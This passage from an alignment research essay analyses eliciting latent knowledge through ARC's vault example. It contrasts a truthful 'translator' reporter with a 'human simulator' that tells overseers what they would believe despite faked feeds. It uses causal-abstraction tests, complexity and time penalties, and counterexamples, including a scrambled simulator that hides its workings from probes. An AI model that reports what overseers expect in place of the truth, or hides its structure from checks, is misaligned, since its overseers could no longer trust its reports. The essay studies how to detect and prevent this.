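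A critic that overlooks one kind of trick is more dangerous, because the wrong labels that remain are then all of that kind, and a simulator can learn them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that we should expect this when AI agents do alignment research, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. There is also reason to discount some early evidence that AI assistance works. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't. This knowledge probably contributed to the good results, and it will help less as models improve.

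Training on fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But the shortcuts that make learning fast may favour the wrong map. For instance, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor could reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the translator will need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where the translator is complicated.

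Their last suggestion is to look for the mistakes after training. If training prefers the translator but a handful of wrong labels makes it favour the simulator, those labels must have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers. One could set aside some situations in which the two maps disagree and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behaviour, to find the labels responsible, then recheck or discard them. This works only if training prefers the translator in the first place. Without that preference, removing every bad label would still leave training with no reason to choose the translator over the simulator.

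*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a later debate proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also allows for mistakes when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may change the judge's answers on up to that fraction. If computing power is unlimited, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

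The significance of the fraction depends on which questions it covers. People may be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, most of which people get wrong. The same problem arises with the vault, because a search for plans whose videos look good will tend to find situations that people misjudge.

A commenter asked how anyone could check $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was to give some questions larger teams and more time, and see how often the answers produced with less effort were wrong. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, but this would measure how high people can set $\varepsilon$, not how often they are actually wrong.

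## What causal abstraction requires of the map

We can test a map by comparing its answers with a person's labels, or by changing a variable inside the predictor. If we set the predictor's variable for the diamond's position to "bag", a good map should return what the owner's model implies about a vault with an empty case. Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, makes this second test precise.

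Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical example in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but when researchers raised it through diet, heart disease increased in some trials and decreased in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects, and different diets raise different kinds. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and a causal model that contains only the total can't summarise the true one.

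### Intervening before and after the map

Call the predictor's causal model $M_L$ and the human's $M_H$, for low-level and high-level. Each model has outside causes that it doesn't explain, such as whether a thief turns up, and a context $u$ fixes all of them. $M_L(u,i)$ is the state that the predictor's equations produce in context $u$ after an intervention $i$. The abstraction map is $\tau$. Two more functions complete the picture: $\omega$ matches each intervention on the predictor with one on the human model, and $\tau_U$ matches contexts with contexts. Interventional consistency then means that, for every context and every allowed intervention,

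$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big).$$

On the left, we intervene in the predictor, let it compute the consequences and then apply the map. On the right, we start from the matching context in the human model and make the matching intervention there. If $i$ is "do nothing", the equation requires only that every undisturbed night in the predictor maps to a night that the owner's equations allow. The equation comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which builds a series of stricter definitions on it.

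We can apply the equation to the small vault by hand, although neither paper involves an AI that answers questions. Suppose the simulator returns the owner's most probable combination of values, which in the order $(D,C,V,G)$ is $(1,0,1,1)$ if the video shows the diamond and $(0,0,0,0)$ if it doesn't. We match setting $C$, $V$ or $G$ in the predictor with setting the same variable in the owner's model, and moving the diamond with setting $D$. We start from a quiet night, with the diamond in its case and nobody faking the feed, for which both maps give $(1,0,1,1)$.

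| Intervention | Predictor afterwards $(X,C,V,G)$ | Owner's model | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the diamond to the bag | (bag, 0, 0, 0) | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) |
| Fake the feed | (case, 1, 1, 1) | (1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,1) | **(1,0,1,1)** |
| Set the video to an empty case | (case, 0, 0, 1) | (1,0,0,1) | (1,0,0,1) | **(0,0,0,0)** |
| Set the guard's finding to "no diamond" | (case, 0, 1, 0) | (1,0,1,0) | (1,0,1,0) | **(1,0,1,1)** |

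The difference is clearest when the video is edited to remove the diamond. In the owner's model, the diamond causes what the video shows, so editing the video does not move the diamond, and the guard would still find it. The simulator infers the diamond's location from the video, so after the edit it outputs that the diamond is gone.

The simulator does better if we only allow interventions that move the diamond. If nobody ever fakes the feed, the video shows the diamond exactly when it is in the case, and the simulator passes every such test. It fails once we include nights with a faked feed. Suppose the feed is fake and the diamond is in its case, so the simulator returns $(1,0,1,1)$. Moving the diamond to the bag doesn't change the video, so the simulator still returns $D=1$, but the owner's model with $D$ set to 0 has $D=0$.

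Without interventions, the simulator is consistent even on those nights, because it takes every value from the video. A map that took $D$ from the video and $G$ from the predictor would sometimes return $D=1$ and $G=0$, violating the owner's equation $G=D$.

These tests assume that we already know which predictor variable corresponds to which human variable. In a trained predictor, we want the map to give us that correspondence.

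### Matching the interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues leave $\omega$ open. Their models include probabilities, and the human model is an exact transformation of the predictor under $\tau$ if some $\omega$ satisfies

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big)=P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. Here $P_L^{\,do(i)}$ gives the probabilities of the predictor's states after the intervention, and applying $\tau$ turns them into probabilities of human states. Every allowed intervention on the human model must have a counterpart in the predictor. The matching must also preserve order: if one intervention sets everything that another sets, and perhaps more, the same must be true of their counterparts. Without that rule, doing nothing in one model could correspond to interfering in the other.

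The simulator can satisfy this definition. Suppose a more trusting owner gives the diamond a 90% chance of being in its case and thinks nobody can fake the feed. The predictor gives the diamond an 80% chance of being there and, independently, a 50% chance that somebody has faked the feed, so the video shows the diamond with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. We allow three interventions on the predictor, which are doing nothing, making the video show the diamond, and making it show an empty case. We match these, in order, with doing nothing, putting the diamond in its case, and taking it out in the owner's model.

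If we don't intervene, the simulator returns $(1,0,1,1)$ with probability 0.9 and $(0,0,0,0)$ with probability 0.1, as the owner's model does. If we set the video, the simulator returns one of those states with certainty, as the owner's model does when we set the diamond. So the owner's model is an exact transformation of the predictor under the simulator, even though on one night in ten the simulator reports a diamond that isn't there. The definition allows this because it lets us count an edit to the footage as a movement of the diamond.

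Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformation accepts pairs of unrelated models. In their extreme example, each model always ends up in a single state and allows no interventions, and the map sends every state of one model to the state where the other always ends up. Their first repair, uniform transformation, requires a match whatever probabilities we give the contexts. The simulator still passes in the vault example, because whatever the predictor's probabilities, we can give the owner's model matching ones by making $D=1$ as likely as a diamond on the screen and giving $C=1$ probability zero.

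They find the same weakness in an example of their own. They add a switch to a model and use a map under which the switch is always on, so the equations for "off" can be anything and the two models still match. Under the simulator's map, "the camera is faked" is likewise a switch that is always off.

Beckers and Halpern therefore make two further changes. First, the map determines which interventions match. Given an intervention that sets some predictor variables, $\tau$ maps every predictor state with those values to a human state. If the results are exactly the human states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention's counterpart sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart. Second, they require $\tau$ to be surjective, so that every state of the human model is the image of at least one predictor state, and they require the same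 of $\tau_U$ for contexts. If the equation for interventional consistency also holds, the human model is a $\tau$-abstraction of the predictor.

Under the translator, putting the diamond in the bag corresponds to $D\leftarrow 0$, as expected. Under the simulator, setting the video to an empty case corresponds to setting all four human variables to 0. The owner's model and the simulator then both return $(0,0,0,0)$, so this edit no longer exposes the simulator as it did earlier. Doing nothing has no counterpart, because the simulator's two possible answers differ in three variables and no choice of fixed values picks out just those two.

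The surjectivity requirement excludes the simulator. The owner's model has sixteen states, counting those that only an intervention could produce. The simulator returns only two of them, neither with $C=1$. If the owner could spot clumsy fakes, the simulator would return $C=1$ on some nights, but it would still return only states that satisfy the owner's equations, of which there are four. The other twelve, such as a diamond in its case behind a blank screen, require an intervention. A more flexible map could recognise the strange states that interventions produce and give special answers for them, so surjectivity is easier to satisfy for a map built to pass the test.

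The translator passes all 648 comparisons. We can leave $X$ alone or set it to one of three values, and leave each of the other variables alone or set it to 0 or 1. That makes 108 interventions, counting doing nothing, in each of the six contexts. The translator passes because replacing "in the case" by $D=1$ turns the predictor's equations into the owner's. The owner's probabilities don't affect the result. An owner who thought the feed was fake every other night would have the same equations, so the translator would still pass.

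### A separate source for each variable

Constructive abstraction, the strictest definition in Beckers and Halpern's paper, also requires each human variable to depend only on its own group of the predictor's variables. These groups don't overlap, and one further group may hold variables that the map ignores. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats it as perhaps the paradigm of causal abstraction, and as especially useful for AI models.

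In their voting example, a detailed model has 99 voters, two advertisements and a vote count, and a simple one replaces the voters with the totals for three blocs of 33. Setting all the votes in a bloc corresponds to setting its total in the simple model, but setting one person's vote has no clear meaning there, because the bloc's total would still depend on the other 32.

In the vault, the translator has a separate source for each human variable, while the simulator takes all four from $V$ and fails. But a map with a shared source isn't always bad. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) checks the conditions for a $\tau$-abstraction on a map from one four-valued variable to two yes-or-no variables, and the map meets them for the interventions chosen. The map can't be constructive, because it has only one low-level variable to divide between two high-level ones.

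Separate sources also have to influence each other in the right way. A real screen has many pixels, so a simulator could take $D$ from one patch of the picture, $V$ from a second and $G$ from a third. But pixels don't affect each other, so blanking the patch for $D$ leaves the other two unchanged. In the owner's model, removing the diamond should change both the video and the guard's finding, so the patches can't stand in for these variables.

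The simulator therefore satisfies exact and uniform transformation, the definitions that let us choose the matching interventions. Beckers and Halpern's abstraction requires surjectivity, which excludes the simulator whatever interventions we allow. Constructive abstraction also excludes it because of its shared source. If we fix the obvious matching in advance and drop surjectivity, the result depends on the interventions. Editing the video, faking the feed or changing the guard's finding exposes the simulator, but moving the diamond exposes it only if the tests include faked feeds. Rubenstein and colleagues similarly note that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

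In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) adapt constructive abstraction to neural networks, treating neurons as the low-level variables. Unlike Beckers and Halpern, they let the map be undefined for some states. They also handle concepts spread over overlapping sets of neurons. In one example, two neurons encode two yes-or-no values in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both values. Rotating the coordinates back separates the values without losing information. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible change of variables before testing whether the abstraction holds, although a sufficiently complicated change could make almost any pair of models match.

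### Scoring an imperfect match

A trained network is unlikely to match a human model exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define degrees of matching. We choose how to measure similarity between two human states, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. The most common score is interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces some of its internal values with the ones from another input, called the source.

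They illustrate this with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious procedure checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to work this way, with four neurons in its first hidden layer for the first check and four others for the second. Suppose the base has two matching pairs, so the answer is "true", and the first pair in the source doesn't match. If we copy the first four neurons from source to base, the network should behave as if the first pair no longer matched, and answer "false". The score is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same output:

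$$\text{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{output of }\tau(M_L\text{ after }i)=\text{output of }M_H\text{ after }\omega(i)\big]\Big].$$

The expectation is over the chosen interventions, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't.

One advantage of swapping is that the network only receives internal values that it produces on real inputs. Real inputs also help to build the map. We can run the network and the procedure on the same input, and map the network's neuron values to the values the procedure computes. Geiger and colleagues warn that this can fail, because two inputs may produce the same neuron values but different values in the procedure. In that case the proposed match is wrong.

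Matching $D$ with the video would fail because the video looks the same on a quiet night and on a night when a thief fakes the feed and takes the diamond. $D$ should be 1 on the first night and 0 on the second. This conflict appears only if the human model computes $D=0$ on the second night. If the owner reads the thief's plan, misunderstands it and computes $D=1$, the video looks like a good match for $D$.

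The score also depends on how often we try each case. Interchange intervention accuracy requires separate sources, so it doesn't apply directly to the simulator, but we can compute a similar score for the vault. In each test, we set $X$ and $C$ and check whether the simulator's $D$ agrees with the owner's model after the matching intervention. If the six combinations are equally common, the simulator agrees on four of them, about 67%. If the tests follow the 10,000 nights used earlier, on ten of which a thief fakes the feed and steals the diamond, it scores 99.9%. A researcher who saw only the second score might well accept the map.

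Taking the worst case instead of the average avoids this. According to Geiger and colleagues, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures the largest error over all low-level interventions, so a single faked night counts in full.

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs of the two models, so the result for the vault depends on which outputs we choose. If we compare only the video, the simulator agrees on all six combinations, because it always reports the video correctly. If we also compare the guard's finding, agreement drops back to four out of six. A researcher could easily choose the video as the output, since predicting it is the predictor's task.

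### The owner inside the predictor

So far the predictor has modelled only the diamond, the camera and the guard. A predictor trained on ordinary footage would also have to predict people, because their beliefs affect what they do on camera. Christiano and colleagues rely on this ability in their rules for counterexamples. They accept that an AI understands a question if it can predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question, since it could use those answers to clarify what the words mean.

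*a problem and three ideas* considers a model that learns to predict both how a human will answer a question and what the real answer is. The two predictions share almost all of their computation, which works out what happens in the world, and differ only in the last step, when the model extracts an answer. Another post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, distinguishes this problem from that of the simulator, which can arise even if the predictor contains no model of a person. A reporter that looks up a predicted person's opinion makes the same mistakes as the simulator, though it gets its answers differently.

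This second kind of reporter is harder to exclude. Suppose the predictor represents the owner, who is at home watching the screen, with four variables for the owner's thoughts. $B_D$ is 1 if the owner believes that the diamond is in its case, and $B_C$ is 1 if the owner believes that somebody has faked the feed. From these, the owner uses the equations of the human model to work out what the screen should show, $B_V$, and what a guard would find, $B_G$. So $B_V=1$ if $B_D=1$ or $B_C=1$, and $B_G=B_D$. Usually the owner believes the screen, but sometimes a friend phones with a true or false tip, so every combination of beliefs about the diamond and the camera occurs on some night.

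A map that reads $D$, $C$, $V$ and $G$ from $B_D$, $B_C$, $B_V$ and $B_G$ gives the simulator's answers on any night without a phone call, but it passes the tests that the simulator failed. It reaches all sixteen states of the human model, and each variable has its own source. If we set $B_V$ to 0 on a quiet night, it returns $(1,0,0,1)$, as the owner's model does. If we allow interventions only on the four belief variables, there are 81 of them, again counting doing nothing, and the map is consistent for every one. The human model is a $\tau$-abstraction of the predictor under this map, by the same definition that the translator satisfies.

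Real people's beliefs are much less tidy than this, so a map of this kind would probably match only approximately. A translator for a real predictor would probably also be approximate, and not necessarily a closer match.

The map is a faithful abstraction of the owner's beliefs, so the definitions are working correctly. They compare the structure of two causal models, and the owner's beliefs about the vault have the same structure as the owner's model of the vault because the beliefs come from that model. This structure doesn't include whether $D$ is about a diamond or about somebody's opinion of a diamond. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that permuting the labels of the variables always gives an exact transformation, and they regard this as a sanity check, because the names in a causal model shouldn't matter. But the owner wants to know about the diamond, so the names matter to them.

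Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, strong abstraction, seems at first to solve this. It requires us to consider every intervention for which the map determines a counterpart. If we set a variable that the map ignores, the counterpart is usually to do nothing, so the change must not affect the map's answers. The belief map ignores the diamond. But if we take the diamond away on a night when the camera works, the picture changes, which changes the owner's belief and so the map's answer, and the belief map fails the requirement.

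But the translator can fail in the same way. Suppose the predictor has a variable for whether the thief has a key to the case, and the owner's model does not. The translator ignores the key, but giving the thief one changes where the diamond ends up. Any detailed predictor will contain many causes like this. Beckers and Halpern discuss a simpler case, in which a detailed model has an object's mass, height and velocity, and a simple one has its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass changes both energies, but corresponds to doing nothing in the simple model. They respond by not allowing that intervention, which is sensible, and we could do the same with the thief's key. But the belief map's defender could equally well not allow interventions on the diamond. Constructive abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, does not test the ignored variables, so both maps satisfy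 it.

Before the test begins, we need to know something about what the variables refer to. We know where the footage, $V$, is in the predictor because it is the predictor's output. Suppose we require the map to take $V$ from there. If we edit the footage on a quiet night to show an empty case, the predicted owner concludes that the diamond has gone, and the belief map returns $D=0$. The owner's model keeps $D=1$, because changing the picture doesn't move the diamond. If we instead change $B_D$ to 0, the footage stays the same, although in the owner's model removing the diamond should change it. The belief map fails both tests because the predicted owner's beliefs are an effect of the footage, whereas the diamond is one of its causes. A reporter that could recognise edited footage might still answer these tests as a translator would and report the owner's beliefs on all other nights.

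## Limits on the map's complexity and computing time

To recognise edited footage, answer correctly during the tests and repeat the owner's beliefs on other nights, a reporter needs a detector for edits, a copy of the owner's model and a procedure for doing inference in that model. The definition of an abstraction map allows all of this, because a map is a function, and a function can contain a whole model of a person. An obvious remedy is to limit the map's complexity or computing time.

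### What an unrestricted map can find

If the reporter can choose which feature of the predictor the words "the diamond is in its case" refer to, it could choose the feature "the owner would say so after watching the video". Every label the owner has written is then true, even for nights when a thief fooled them. The reporter's answers always match the owner's, but they no longer describe the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry about this most where a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. They say the structure that evaluators hope to find could then easily come from the reporter itself, and that researchers who interpret a network by hand face the same danger.

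Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks were common. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. Critics replied that if we can choose any mapping, almost everything computes almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, review this history and warn that loosening the limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They think that what an internal state represents depends partly on which computation the system carries out, since the computation determines which parts of the system count as variables. So if we allow a mapping flexible enough to find any computation in the predictor, we can also find a state that "represents" a safe diamond.

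Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. They start from constructive abstraction and allow a reversible recoding of each layer before dividing it into separate groups. The tests are interchange interventions, or swaps. The network's inputs and outputs must correspond directly to those of the high-level procedure, so the map has freedom only in between. The theorem needs five assumptions:

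- The possible inputs are countable, so that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state (the values of all the neurons in a layer), so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the procedure's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
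- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Under these assumptions, any procedure that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

The proof recodes one layer at a time. If the inputs are countable, so are the hidden states that a layer can reach, and each state can have its own real number. We recode the layer so that every coordinate contains a number that identifies the entire hidden state. Any single coordinate then reveals the input, so the function that reads a variable from its coordinate can compute the input and run the procedure as far as that variable. Every undisturbed run therefore matches.

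A swap copies one coordinate from another run and usually creates a combination of numbers that no ordinary run produces. We can still work out from this combination the values of the procedure's variables, and therefore what the procedure would output. To continue the run, we undo the recoding, and we can choose which hidden state the new combination turns into. We choose an unused one from which the rest of the network produces the required output. The third assumption guarantees enough of these states for every combination to have its own, which keeps the recoding reversible. The spare neurons carry earlier values forward to later layers. The map itself therefore computes the procedure's output and selects a hidden state that leads the network to produce it.

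In the vault example, the simulator failed the test for constructive abstraction because all four of its answers came from the video, but after this recoding each answer can have its own coordinate. One procedure works out from the plan whether the screen will show a diamond, stores the result in a variable named $D$, and copies $D$ to the screen. It predicts the video correctly every night, even when the feed is faked. If the predictor satisfies the assumptions, both this procedure and one in which $D$ tracks the diamond are abstractions of the predictor.

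The theorem relies on real numbers with unlimited digits, whereas a 16-bit number in a computer can take at most 65,536 values. Sutter and colleagues also describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and every swap. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training could find such a map from limited data.

### Maps of increasing power

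The experiment used three kinds of trained map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to assign to each variable. A linear map can also rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates. The most powerful is a neural network that can be run backwards.

Their first task is the earlier one about two pairs, but with lists of four numbers instead of shapes. The network has three layers of 16 neurons. They scored the maps by interchange intervention accuracy on swaps not used in training. With linear maps, the score for the procedure that checks both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two results separate there. With a ten-layer non-linear map, the score was almost perfect in every layer of the network.

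The most complex maps still scored over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed procedure has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps matched the procedure to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training began. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to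 perfect only at the end.

Linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that these maps may also be learning the task. The researchers have an intuition that linear maps show what the model has really learned, but they say they can't justify it formally.

In another experiment, the map scored poorly on sentences whose names had not appeared in its training data. This suggests that the successful maps had partly memorised the names, and that testing maps on new material will expose some of the bad ones. But this kind of test won't catch a human simulator, which contains a working model of a person and will predict that person's answers as well in new cases as in old ones.

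### Penalising complexity

The simulator has to specify the whole human model and how to do inference in it. The translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, which at first sight seems simpler. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the answers}+\lambda\times\text{penalty on the reporter}.$$

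In the example code, the complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. If the labels contain no mistakes, both maps have the same loss on the answers, so the map with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

Another option is to train a reporter to answer only one question. This would make the translator's task much easier, while the simulator would still need most of the human model. A single trustworthy answer could then help train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it.

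The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same while the translator's can keep growing. For example, a predictor that models the world as rigid bodies needs a fairly simple translator to report how many people are in a room, but the translator may get more complicated with each move to molecules, atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues accept that this can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. However, they think translation might already be quite complex for existing networks.

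People in the Game of Life universe recognise five kinds of object with a characteristic form, the largest of which has 13 live cells. The translator needs a table of their patterns, and the simulator needs the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. Suppose there is a series of universes in which the objects behave similarly but have larger and larger patterns. Each pattern fills a box of $n$ cells and has no description shorter than listing every cell, at one bit each. Suppose also that the human model takes 1,000 bits, plus $\log_2 n$ bits for the size of each kind of object.

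| Cells in each box | Translator's table | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 bits | 1,020 bits |
| 256 | 1,280 bits | 1,040 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | about 1,100 bits |

The translator is simpler until the boxes reach a little over 200 cells, after which the penalty favours the simulator. People can describe a spaceship of a million cells by its size and speed, without knowing how its cells are arranged. A large pattern made of repeated pieces would take little space to store, so the example depends on patterns with no short description, which the breaker is allowed to choose as the worst case. Apart from its beliefs about how the grid starts, the predictor consists of three rules, so the translator can be far more complex than the model it translates.

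### Penalising computing time

A limit on computing time looks more promising than a limit on complexity. Inference takes a lot of computing time, and the simulator has to do it in the human model to answer even a simple question. The translator can look up the results of inference that the predictor has already done. The time saved might also grow as the predictor improves.

Looking up an answer can also be slow. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, answering almost any question may require reading a large number of them. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern to confirm that an object is present, so a million-cell spaceship takes a million checks. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so their inference slows down much less than the translator's lookup does. They also assume that extracting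 the observations takes little computation. Counting the live cells in a large region takes more, but the predictor already has to do it to forecast the counts, so the simulator can reuse the result.

The breaker also needs the simulator's inference to be tractable. Exact inference in a realistic human model is infeasible, but the simulator only has to solve the problems that affect its training score, and the translator may also fail on the hardest ones, such as encrypted messages.

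The penalty works only if some training questions take a lot of computation to answer by human inference but little for anyone who knows what really happened. The translator must also save more time than any shortcut the simulator could take. Christiano and colleagues know of no way to guarantee such questions, but they can't rule them out, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would even accept a reporter that uses translation as one of several ways to save time, because someone might be able to extract the translator from it.

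### Reporters that fit many predictors

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would give nonsense in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A simulator only needs the location of the predicted video, so it works with many predictors. This suggests penalising a reporter for working with too many predictors.

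Christiano and colleagues estimate how many predictors a reporter fits from how complex the simplest one is. If $L(P)$ is the complexity of the real predictor $P$, and $P'$ is the simplest predictor for which the reporter's answers look plausible to a human, the penalty is roughly

$$L(P)-L(P')+\text{complexity of the reporter}.$$

A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so $P'$ has to be complex, which lowers the penalty. The table below uses invented numbers for a complex predictor and a simple one. It includes a simulator that stores a description of the real predictor and gives absurd answers when attached to any other.

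| Reporter | Complexity | $L(P')$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex predictor, $L(P)=1{,}000$** | | | |
| Translator | 300 | 280 | 1,020 |
| Simulator | 100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Simulator that checks its predictor | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| **Simple predictor, $L(P)=100$** | | | |
| Translator | 5,000 | at most 100 | at least 5,000 |
| Simulator | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Simulator that checks its predictor | 200 | 100 | 200 |

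With the complex predictor, the translator has the lowest penalty, although it is three times as complex as the ordinary simulator. This ranking depends on the weights. If $L(P)-L(P')$ counted double, the translator's penalty would rise to 1,740, while the checking simulator's would stay at 1,100. Checking also takes little time, because one random spot check before each answer is enough to spoil some answers whenever the predictor is wrong.

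The method fails when the predictor is simple. The real predictor always fits, so $P'$ can never be more complex than the real predictor. If that predictor has complexity 100, a translator of complexity 5,000 can recover at most 100. The Game of Life is an example, since a few rules govern a huge number of cells.

One could object that a realistic predictor is never this simple, since it must also model people to predict their behavior. Christiano and colleagues reply that this part of the predictor gives neither the translator nor the simulator an advantage, because both describe equally fully how people answer questions. They don't regard the question as completely settled.

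Two entrants to ARC's contest wanted to go further and penalise a reporter if a small change would make it fit many predictors. Others wanted to search the reporter for signs of a human model, for example by testing whether another AI could predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. ARC's counterexample to all of these proposals is a simulator scrambled to hide how it works. Cryptographers think it may be possible to rewrite a program so that it behaves as before but can be used only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals, and if the simulator is far simpler than the translator, it would still be simpler after scrambling.

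### Training reporters in sequence

Other prize-winning entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters. One way is to start with a weak predictor, for which the translator is simpler than the simulator, and make the predictor stronger in small steps. At each step, the penalty applies only to the change from the previous reporter. Suppose each step requires 20 units of change to the translator, and switching to a simulator requires 100. Over fifty steps the translator's changes add up to 1,000 units, but at each step updating the translator still requires less change than switching.

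However, a single large step would be enough to lose the translator. The predictor might develop a new way of representing the world alongside the old one, use the old one until the new one predicts better, and then discard it. If updating the translator at that step takes 150 units, training favors the simulator. The simulator also needs almost no updating afterwards, because it only has to find the video, so later steps don't favor a return to the translator.

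The builder could use the last good reporter to label difficult nights for its successor, including nights that fool people. This would help with any trick that the old predictor could model, but not with an attack that only the new predictor can predict, such as the one that exploits transistors.

### Choosing the limit

Write $K_T$ for the cost of the translator and $K_S$ for the cost of the simulator, in whichever units the limit uses. A limit $B$ admits the translator and excludes the simulator only if

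$$K_T\le B<K_S.$$

If the simulator is simpler and faster to run than the translator, no limit on complexity and computing time can rule out the simulator while allowing the translator. If the translator is simpler and faster, some limit works, but we don't know which, because we have neither map and can't measure their complexity or computing time.

If the limit is too low, the map can also fail to find information that the network contains, as experiments by Sutter and colleagues illustrate. One of their procedures for the first task copies the first item into a variable. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it, even though further experiments suggested that the network's hidden states contained the item. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough. They also cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers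 on a helix, so simple linear maps alone might miss some of the information in a model.

To avoid choosing a single limit, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and distrusting a plan if any reporter warns of tampering. A faulty reporter will most likely repeat what a human would think, so a warning that no human would have given deserves attention even if the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another. The method also gives no protection if every reporter is a simulator.

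Correct answers to very hard questions would help to narrow the gap between $K_T$ and $K_S$. Suppose we had a list of questions that people get wrong, with the true answers, and the translator were the simplest reporter to get them all right. We could also get them all right by taking a simulator and storing the corrections next to it. The translator can't be more complex than this patched simulator, so

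$$K_T\le K_S+\text{length of the corrections},$$

apart from a small constant for the instructions to look them up. The size of the predictor doesn't appear in this bound. If one list of moderate length were enough for every predictor, the translator's complexity could not keep growing as predictors got larger.

The same inequality shows how long the list of corrections has to be. In the Game of Life with million-cell boxes, the translator is about five million bits longer than the simulator. If each correction takes 100 bits to store, a complexity penalty starts to favour the translator after about 50,000 corrections. With fewer corrections, the patched simulator is simpler but still wrong about every question that isn't on the list.

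The reporter might sometimes be able to store a few facts instead of a long list. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks, and a human who knows only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. Those facts might pick out one arrangement of quarks, which the reporter could then search for. The search would take a lot of computing, and its description must also exclude the human simulator, which fits the same facts. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether any simple description does this.

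## Tying the map to the causes of the observations

A limit on a map's size or speed does not restrict where in the predictor the map gets its information. The simulator needs the predicted video, while the translator needs the variables the predictor used to compute it, such as the diamond's position. The predictor computes those variables before the video, so we could try to favour the translator by penalizing maps that read from late in the computation.

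### Charging for late variables

Christiano and colleagues let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalize it for all the computation that produced them. This resembles attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a neural network and preferring those at earlier layers. The penalty alone would push the reporter to read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work, so they also penalize the reporter's own computation.

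Suppose the predictor simulates a ten-hour night one hour at a time, using one unit of computation per hour. In hour 2 a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and in hour 9 the screen rips in front of the camera. The translator reads as far as hour 2 and answers "gone" after 2 units. The simulator needs 9 units, because the owner's conclusion depends on whether the screen holds. A reporter that looks up the predicted owner's beliefs needs at least as many, since the predictor works out those beliefs after the footage.

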